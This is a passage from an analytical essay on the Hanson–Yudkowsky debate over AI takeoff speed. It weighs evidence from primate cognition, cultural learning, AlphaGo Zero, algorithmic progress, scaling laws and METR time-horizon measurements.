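| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on social ones. The largest difference was in copying a solution, the skill that matters most for accumulating culture. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about causes, so Herrmann and colleagues considered another explanation, that people may have a general talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

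The tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence of similar general ability than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers with much of their mental development ahead of them. The tests may also miss important differences in general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for birds. If a raven can match an ape on these tests, a chimpanzee that matches a child on half of them may still have much less general ability. The children's lead in copying is better evidence for Hanson's view, since it is very large and appears before they can read.

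### A larger brain of the same kind

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count brain cells by dissolving brain tissue and counting the nuclei left in the liquid. The usual estimate for the human brain is now 86 billion neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, by Herculano-Houzel's group, the human brain has the weight and proportions expected of a primate with as many neurons as humans have, so it looks like an ordinary primate brain scaled up.

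Total neuron count alone does not explain ability. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, which left about 6 billion for everything else. The human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in language and planning, has about 16 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024).

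These figures are also imprecise. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) compared the available studies and put the human total between 61 and 99 billion neurons. If the chimpanzee estimate is right, humans have between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many as chimpanzees.

The finding that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain complicates both men's arguments. It suggests that human ancestors did not need a radically new design, which counts against the idea of a single brilliant insight. But it also suggests that making the same design about three times larger can have enormous consequences, and an AI can get more hardware far faster than a primate can evolve a larger brain. Neuron counts don't measure how the cells connect, so a small but important change in wiring could still have accompanied the growth. AI developers have since repeatedly enlarged their models by much more than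 a factor of three, and no single increase has produced a comparable leap.

### Lost explorers and Tasmania

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases of intelligent people who struggled to survive without the right cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes of nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it safely. When the explorers began to gather and grind nardoo themselves, apparently without all the necessary steps, they grew weaker however much they ate. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

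Burke and Wills had modern human brains and still could not work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations. This fits Hanson's view of content well, but it is only an anecdote, and exhausted men with little time to experiment are a poor test of what intelligence can discover.

Henrich's other main case is a whole society, the Tasmanians, whom rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Archaeological evidence suggests that they later stopped making bone tools and eating most kinds of fish. In 2004 Henrich argued that a population of a few thousand had been too small to preserve its most difficult skills. In his model, each person tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by α, but results vary, and β measures the spread. Among *N* learners, a few may do better than the person they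 copied. Average skill then changes each generation by roughly −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*). If α is eight times β, skill improves only in populations above about 1,700 and gradually declines in smaller ones.

Other researchers have disputed both the model and the history. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment than on their numbers. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because getting other food, such as seals, was a better use of their time. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small groups lose knowledge when isolated, a claim that would, if true, support Hanson's argument against a self-sufficient project.

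### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can copy

Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on many researchers' belief that only people could learn from others a skill too difficult to invent alone. In one, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts. To get them, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None managed it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to do it.

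Alice Bridges and colleagues tested bumblebees on a two-step box. A bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. No untrained bee solved the box alone, and even the bees trained as demonstrators needed a temporary reward for the first step. But a third of the bees that spent time with a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward.

These experiments show that animals can pass on a skill they would be unlikely to discover for themselves, but people designed both solutions and no animal improved them, so this is not evidence of culture building up. The human advantage now looks more like a difference of degree in how accurately people copy and how often someone adds an improvement.

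A difference in degree could still have had a large effect. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on copying errors. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives about ten rounds of copying on average. At 95% it survives about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. A modest improvement in the brain could therefore let a species keep far more of what it discovers. A commenter on the essay objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can keep might rise gradually as copying improves, even if each skill has a sharp threshold.

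This makes the choice between brain design and culture less stark than it was in the debate. The brain may have changed only slightly and still supported a culture that grew with no obvious limit.

### Whether evolution was trying

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave another reason not to expect AI to repeat the human jump. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so natural selection only weakly favoured those abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved them could go unused for millions of years. Once the abilities became valuable, they could improve quickly. Even then, an individual gained little from passing knowledge to the next generation, although the group gained a lot. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expected AI's usefulness to improve more steadily.

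In the comments on Ngo's essay, one of Christiano's defenders compared this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and improves at it suddenly, but only because he had been working on something else. Quintin Pope also argued, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Culture removed that obstacle, but AI developers never faced it, since they can save a trained model and keep building on it.

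In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that natural selection had favoured brains that were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and that those brains turned out to be able to build nuclear power plants. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he argued, a small change to something like a chimpanzee had opened up a huge range of new abilities.

He is right that the human case shows such a change is possible. Christiano's reply is about whether developers would come upon it suddenly, and his argument has some force there because developers look for partial successes and can sell them. Ngo raised two doubts about this argument. First, culture may be of little use to a species until its memory and social skills are already good, in which case even deliberate selection would have produced a jump. Ngo gave a 40% chance that this is the main reason other animals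 lack advanced culture, and 45% that the main reason is that selection had not favoured it. Second, developers may overlook something important, as most AI researchers did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of them in 1969.

Ngo also noted a point in Christiano's favour. An animal has to do everything necessary to stay alive, so half an ability, such as half a language, may be worthless to it. An unfinished AI can still be useful because people can do what it cannot.

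### A newcomer that can read

Language models change what the comparison between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. Hanson emphasised that a new AI in a basement would know hardly anything. Training on human writing supports his view that content matters, but one training run can supply so much of it that a lack of content need not hold a newcomer back for long.

Yudkowsky anticipated this at Jane Street, where he said that an AI could quickly take the content it needed from the internet. He was right, but he imagined that programmers would first build an intelligent machine from a few key insights and then let it read. Language models instead acquired much of their intelligence from the text itself. They also lack much of the knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as the skills people learn by watching an expert at work.

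An AI that has absorbed existing culture must still add to it to surpass people. Yudkowsky expected this to happen quickly, because a mind running a million times faster than ours could do 2,400 years of thinking, the time since Socrates, in less than a day. Hanson replied that computers had been fast for decades without greatly changing economic growth, because innovation depends mostly on having good ideas and trying them in the right places. Human evolution cannot settle this disagreement, because no earlier species started with a body of written knowledge and could think at the speed of a computer.

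The comparison with chimpanzees is a poor guide to whether a takeoff would be local for a different reason. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that chimpanzees could not copy a better brain, but people could copy one another's ideas, so no single tribe kept all the benefits of language. Rival AI developers are more like the tribes, since they too can copy one another. The comparison fits better between AIs as a group and people.

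## Insight, computing power or accumulated knowledge: what drove AI progress

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about chimpanzees partly because they could learn so little from the AI systems of 2008. Researchers have since built far more capable systems, and how they did it bears on whether a takeoff would be local. If the progress came from a few insights, a small team might find the next one and get far ahead of everyone else. A team in a basement would have had little chance if progress needed huge amounts of hardware or human knowledge.

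In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn checked the debate's predictions in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Using only one book, the MIRI edition of the debate, made it harder to cherry-pick either man's best or worst guesses. 1a3orn kept the predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared, and asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by events. Five predictions seemed fairly easy to judge and two harder.

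| Prediction, as Yudkowsky would put it | 1a3orn's judgement |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky was right |
| AI will arrive before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Hanson was right |
| Improvements in one AI project will rarely help another | Hanson was right |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson was right |
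| Human knowledge matters little if the architecture is right | Unclear, perhaps slightly Hanson |
| Simple architectures will work across many fields | Unclear, as Yudkowsky may not have predicted it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though people who weigh the topics differently could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One thought Yudkowsky was right about exchanging knowledge, because developers usually train a new model from scratch instead of reusing the insides of an old one. Another thought each man had been badly wrong about something important, but that Yudkowsky was right that AI would come fairly soon and be very general, and Hanson was right about the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output. A third said that if people still argue over how a prediction turned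 out, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

That last complaint is fair for the two unclear rows, but less fair for Cyc or computing power. A bigger limitation is that none of the seven predictions is about foom itself. They test the assumptions behind each man's view. Someone could be wrong about several of them and still be right about how AI develops once it can do its own research.

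### Cyc and brain emulation

Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc, a collection of facts that its staff entered by hand in a logical form, for instance by linking "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as". In 2008 he praised its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import it, though he added that it gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI any time soon. By 2011 he acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. Its makers now claim 25 million such statements, but the leading AI systems do not need them.

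In the comments on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky had proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than counting and some simple logic. Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

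Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but language models make his test look less decisive. A language model receives text as numbered fragments, and its developers could reassign the numbers at random before training without making the model worse. It learns what each fragment means from the fragments around it.

Hanson was also wrong, so far, in thinking brain emulation slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, but a map is not a working emulation, and the fly has about 140,000 neurons compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. 1a3orn counted this only slightly in Yudkowsky's favour because both men had been very unsure about dates. The mistake helps Hanson's case against a local takeoff, since emulation was the main exception he allowed.

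### Go without human games

In October 2017 Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo Zero as new evidence for his side. The original AlphaGo had begun by studying games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero, its successor, started with only the rules and played against itself, at first making random moves. For each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program then used those suggestions to look further ahead. Because the search usually found better moves than the network alone, DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search, which made the next search stronger. According to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017), the new program beat an earlier version by 100 games to none after three days of training.

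Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. He understood Hanson to be claiming that such knowledge would stop an AI from improving quickly. He added that one laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, instead of depending on parts from many specialised suppliers, and that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond any human player in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that he would not have predicted its progress, which had been faster than even his own view suggested.

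Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that easily beat people at jobs such as sorting lists or finding trends in data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted it was close to the last one needed. In his experience, most useful software combines simple tools in very complicated ways, and getting the details right takes most of the work.

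One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had removed this kind of detail. Earlier chess and Go programs relied on a lot of hand-built knowledge, whereas the new one did better with hardly any. This is a good point about the program's design, but Go is unusually well suited to learning without human help. The rules are exact, it is always clear who won, and practice games need only computing time. DeepMind reported 4.9 million games of self-play in the three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

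AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that an AI can replace human knowledge with its own experience when it can practice quickly. It is much weaker evidence about fields such as medicine or manufacturing, where each trial may take weeks. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and called it a new assumption that people should write down and test. The evidence from later game programs is mixed. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players cannot see everything their opponent does, first learned from recordings of human games. 1a3orn also listed OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 as needing human data, but this seems to be an error, since OpenAI trained it through self-play, with some help from hand-written rules and rewards.

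### Language models and reasoning by trial and error

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the most general AI systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which their developers put a lot of effort into choosing. 1a3orn noted that Google's PaLM 2 paper credited 18 people for work on data, more than for work on the architecture. In 2011 Hanson predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". 1a3orn gave him only a fraction of a point for this, because it was not certain that language models were a better guide to future AI than AlphaGo Zero.

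Developers have since combined the two methods in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They train these models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many approaches and the training strengthens whatever led to success. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an experiment called R1-Zero. The company took a model already trained on ordinary text and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, without providing worked examples of good reasoning to copy. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

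The second stage of this training resembles AlphaGo Zero's, but the first depends on human writing. Without the first stage, the model could not have read the questions. This kind of reinforcement learning works best when answers are easy to check, and a proof or a program is easier to check than a business plan. If developers find good ways to score less clear-cut work, AIs could learn more from their own practice and depend less on what people already know. Yudkowsky's argument from Go would then apply to many more tasks.

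OpenAI's models show how much the second stage can matter. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, which follows the initial training on general text and includes reinforcement learning. Epoch thought the new methods were probably not ready for use at GPT-4.5's scale, and that OpenAI didn't want to take the time to prepare them. It expected the next flagship model to use more compute again. A better method can therefore replace a great deal of hardware for a while, until developers learn to use it at larger scale.

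### One general system or thousands of parts

Hanson had expected broad intelligence to need thousands of separate, well-tuned modules. Yudkowsky later cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as evidence against this. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", so the human brain must contain something more general. He wrote that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and could do more kinds of task than he had expected, so reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than he had argued at the time.

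1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument, though Yudkowsky may well have made it elsewhere. Yudkowsky had predicted that a machine able to replace a human researcher in biology would also be able to learn many other jobs, but that claim is about what the machine could do and implies little about how simple it would be. In any case, he was closer than Hanson on this point, even if he did not predict language models.

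In his answer about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson wrote that the best evidence on whether broad abilities need complexity would be the complexity of broadly capable systems, once people had built some. Language models are the broadest systems anyone has built, and a single network can translate, write programs and answer legal questions without a separate hand-built module for each task. By Hanson's own standard, this is substantial evidence against the way he expected AI to develop.

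Hanson could reply that the complexity is still there, in the billions of weights that training adjusts. Some large models also divide their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each piece of text. But training decides what each group does. If training can automatically produce the equivalent of hand-built modules, his case against a small project is much weaker.

The two men also disagreed about how many insights AI still needed. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed about ten, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. 1a3orn thought the record fit Hanson's view better, and cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A commenter replied that the main difference was probably that GPT-4 used far more computing power, and that engineers often need many clever fixes to build the first version of something that later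 turns out to be simple.

In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, and they publish their methods. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 69 such improvements and cost about $170,000. The contest fits Hanson's picture of gradual improvement well, but it cannot show how much the invention of the basic architecture contributed, because every participant starts with the same one.

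### Algorithms and computing power

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was his guess in December 2008 that a mind roughly as capable as a human one could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996. He called this a "very rough eyeball estimate", but it fitted his view that algorithms mattered far more than computing power. Hanson wrote in 2011 that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

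The next year, a neural network called AlexNet won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neural networks were decades old, but AlexNet's designers used graphics chips, which let them train a much larger one in about a week. 1a3orn reports that the computing power used to train leading AI systems then doubled every six months until 2020. That is 16 doublings, or about 65,000-fold growth.

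Yudkowsky has since suggested that AI needed so much hardware because researchers were not clever enough to do without it. He may be right, since people making progress with more computing power doesn't prove that a mind needs that much. But his original scenario also depended on people finding the efficient method, which they haven't done so far.

Some of 1a3orn's readers still thought the verdict was too harsh. One guessed that researchers in 2008 would have made a lot of progress if they had been given modern research papers, even without modern chips. Another pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop. 1a3orn replied that Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind that could go on learning, whereas the laptop models of 2023 were not human-level and could not go on learning. Laptop models have improved since then, but their developers still train them on far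 larger machines.

Researchers usually separate the two causes by estimating how much less computing power newer methods need to reach an old level of performance. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement for language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was five to fourteen months, equivalent to algorithms improving 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. They found that growth in computing power had contributed even more to performance. In December 2025 Ho and another group of colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts many tests on a single scale. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than those in earlier work, but broadly consistent with them.

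A price comparison shows why the effects of better software and better hardware are hard to separate. Willison (2026) quoted figures for training a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The original run cost about $43,000, while a newer program can do slightly better for about $73, nearly 600 times less. The price of an hour on one chip fell from $8 to about $3, and the number of chip-hours fell from about 5,400 to 24. But the drop in chip-hours comes from much faster chips as well as better software, so it does not measure algorithms alone.

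Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined the algorithmic part more closely in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time, those innovations together explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in published research added less than another tenfold gain, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

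They traced most of the remaining gain to a single change, from an older network called the LSTM to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Including this effect, they accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold, although that figure relies on extrapolating from small experiments to much larger models. Nobody can give one exact split between algorithms and computing power, because the value of an algorithm depends on how much hardware runs it.

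### Why both men can claim the transformer

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. An LSTM reads text in order and has to compress what it has read into a limited memory. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier part of the text it is working on. During training, it can also process all parts of a passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations at the same time.

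The history of the transformer partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky can point out that this one fairly simple idea produced most of the measured gain in efficiency, and that the same design works for text, images and sound. This is much closer to his few deep insights than to Hanson's thousands of modules. Hanson can reply that the transformer was a new form of an old method, and that it became powerful only with huge amounts of computing power and human writing. Many people have also improved it since.

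Hanson's part of that history has so far mattered more to the question of a local takeoff. Gundlach's results suggest that a team with the idea of the transformer and one 2008 desktop would have gained only a small part of the idea's eventual value. Google also published the idea, so it did not keep the advantage to itself. An equally important insight today might remain secret for longer, and a company that already owned hundreds of thousands of chips could use it at full scale almost immediately. A large firm could then pull ahead through hardware and secrecy together, a possibility that was largely missing from the argument over basements.

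## Scaling laws and diminishing returns

A company that owns more chips than its rivals can pull ahead only if more chips make its models better. Researchers have measured this effect and fitted *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, training data and computing power. Each further improvement requires far more resources than the one before, which at first sight suggests a slow takeoff, but AI has improved quickly throughout the years in which developers have relied on these laws.

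### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

The error in these formulas is called the *loss*. A language model gives a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next and ln is the natural logarithm. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

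Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights. They found that the loss, *L*, followed a simple power law in each of three resources:

| Formula | Resource in short supply |
|---|---|
| *L* = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup> | *N*, the number of weights, leaving out those that store the vocabulary |
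| *L* = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *D*)<sup>0.095</sup> | *D*, the number of text fragments in the training data |
| *L* = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / *C*)<sup>0.050</sup> | *C*, the training compute, in units of 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations |

Each formula assumes that the other resources are plentiful, and the last also assumes that developers divide their compute optimally between model size and data. The large constants depend on how researchers cut text into fragments, so their values aren't fundamental. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls. For example, doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.95. These trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the network's depth and width had little effect.

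At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and combined size and data in one formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

Here *E* is the loss that no model can get below, because even a perfect predictor can't always know what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data.

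| Symbol | Role | 2022 value | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | Loss that always remains | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | Scale of the loss due to limited size | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | How quickly more weights reduce that loss | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| *B* | Scale of the loss due to limited data | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | How quickly more data reduces that loss | 0.28 | 0.366 |

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-fitted the 2022 formula to 240 of the original results, which they recovered from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the published formula fitted those results badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication had added a further error. The published formula implied that developers should use about 70 text fragments per weight. The re-fit gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's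 team had used for its own best model.

That model, Chinchilla, showed how much developers could gain by splitting compute better between model size and data. Kaplan's team had advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

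A formula that fits existing models well can still give misleading predictions for much larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the models used to fit it and the models it was used to predict.

### What it takes to halve the loss

Under Kaplan's formula, multiplying compute by *x* multiplies the loss by *x*<sup>−0.05</sup>. Halving the loss therefore takes 2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much compute.

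Hoffmann's formula gives a much smaller number for a different task, halving the reducible loss (everything above *E*). If developers always choose the best balance of model size and data, this loss scales as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). With the published exponents, this power is about −0.154, so halving the loss takes 2<sup>1/0.154</sup>, or roughly 90, times the compute. With the re-fit exponents, it takes about 49 times the compute.

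The answers differ mainly because Kaplan's formula has no floor on the loss. His team saw no levelling-off in its data, though it acknowledged that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero. Hoffmann's published formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor and 0.25 is reducible. No amount of compute could halve the total, because half of 1.94 is below the floor. Using 90 times the compute would halve the reducible part to about 0.12, but cut the total by only 6%. Kaplan's formula predicts that the same increase would cut the total by 20%. Hoffmann's formula is therefore no more optimistic than Kaplan's, even though a factor of 90 is far smaller than a factor of a million.

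### From loss to useful work

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the scaling laws show extremely poor returns. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources and would worry if each further step needed another such increase. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, but Ord thought the compute needed for further improvement still rose just as steeply. He also pointed to OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, where the score on a mathematics contest rose in a straight line only because the compute axis was logarithmic. Yudkowsky had described the same pattern in 2013 as an "intelligence fizzle".

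Ord still considered AI's progress over time impressive. Developers had started from such small budgets that they could multiply their spending many times, and the possible benefits were large enough to justify it. He acknowledged that AI's practical value might grow much faster than one would expect from the technical measures.

Ord's figures also depend on how error is measured. He told 80,000 Hours that, under the scaling law, halving the remaining error takes a million times more compute. But he was using total loss, which includes uncertainty that no model could remove, so his figure exaggerates the difficulty of reducing avoidable errors. Loss is also logarithmic, so halving it can greatly improve the model's predictions. In Ord's example from the Kaplan paper, loss falls from 6 to 3, which raises the typical probability assigned to the correct text fragment from about 0.25% to 5%,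 a twentyfold gain.

Because the loss is averaged over all text, a model could become far more useful by improving on a few difficult fragments while its average loss barely changes. Many fragments are easy to guess, such as the end of a common phrase, but one wrong symbol may make a whole program fail. By Kaplan's formula, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only about 19%, but people could easily see that GPT-3 wrote better than GPT-2.

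*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why loss understates progress. Suppose a model has a constant probability *p* of getting each step of a task right, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *H* steps is *p*<sup>*H*</sup>, so it succeeds with probability *s* on tasks of length *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with a 50% chance of success |
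|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Ord similarly proposed that AI agents have a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task, so their success rate also falls exponentially as tasks get longer.

Sinha's team tested models on a deliberately simple task. It gave them a list of common words, each with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got nearly every first step right, yet even the best of these fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably longer. Accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the formula's assumption of a constant error rate. When the researchers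 inserted mistakes into a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

The experiment shows that a test of single steps can miss a large improvement. It doesn't show that longer tasks take little extra compute, because raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% means removing nine errors out of ten. When errors are rare, doubling the length of task a model can complete requires halving its error rate per step. If that rate fell only as fast as the reducible loss in Hoffmann's published formula, each doubling would need about 90 times the compute. Ord and Sinha can therefore both be right, and which of them better describes AI depends on how much compute it takes to remove the remaining errors.

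### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure task length directly. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

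Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave these rounded values:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Growth is clearly fast, but estimates of its speed vary. METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 showed the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubling about every seven months. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Part of the change came from lower estimates for old models, such as two versions of GPT-4 (down 35% and 57%), and higher estimates for new ones, such as GPT-5 (up 55%). Before METR updated its chart in November, it showed a doubling about every four months.

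The newest models had also become too capable for the test. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours weeks later, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. If o1's value is correct, the lower bound implies that the horizon has doubled about every five months since o1, and the upper bound implies about every two months.

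*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

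Critics doubt that even an accurate time horizon reveals much about ordinary work. Nathan Witkin objected in *Against the METR graph* that a computer could score every task automatically, that no task involved dealing with other agents, and that METR had timed too few people. Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with internal figures from Google and OpenAI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's own adjustment, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

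Part of that gap may come from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the project may work up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. These criticisms are a good reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace a person for 12 hours. They are weaker evidence against the upward trend, though Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure had also grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

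### Progress beside its inputs

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier analysis, using data up to December 2025, found growth of about 15 points a year and that the score had grown almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

Naam reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so a steady rise of 14 or 15 points a year would double the horizon roughly every four months. The same models follow a straight line in points and an exponential curve in horizon length, so the shape of a chart alone cannot show whether returns are diminishing. Comparing progress with what developers put in is more useful.

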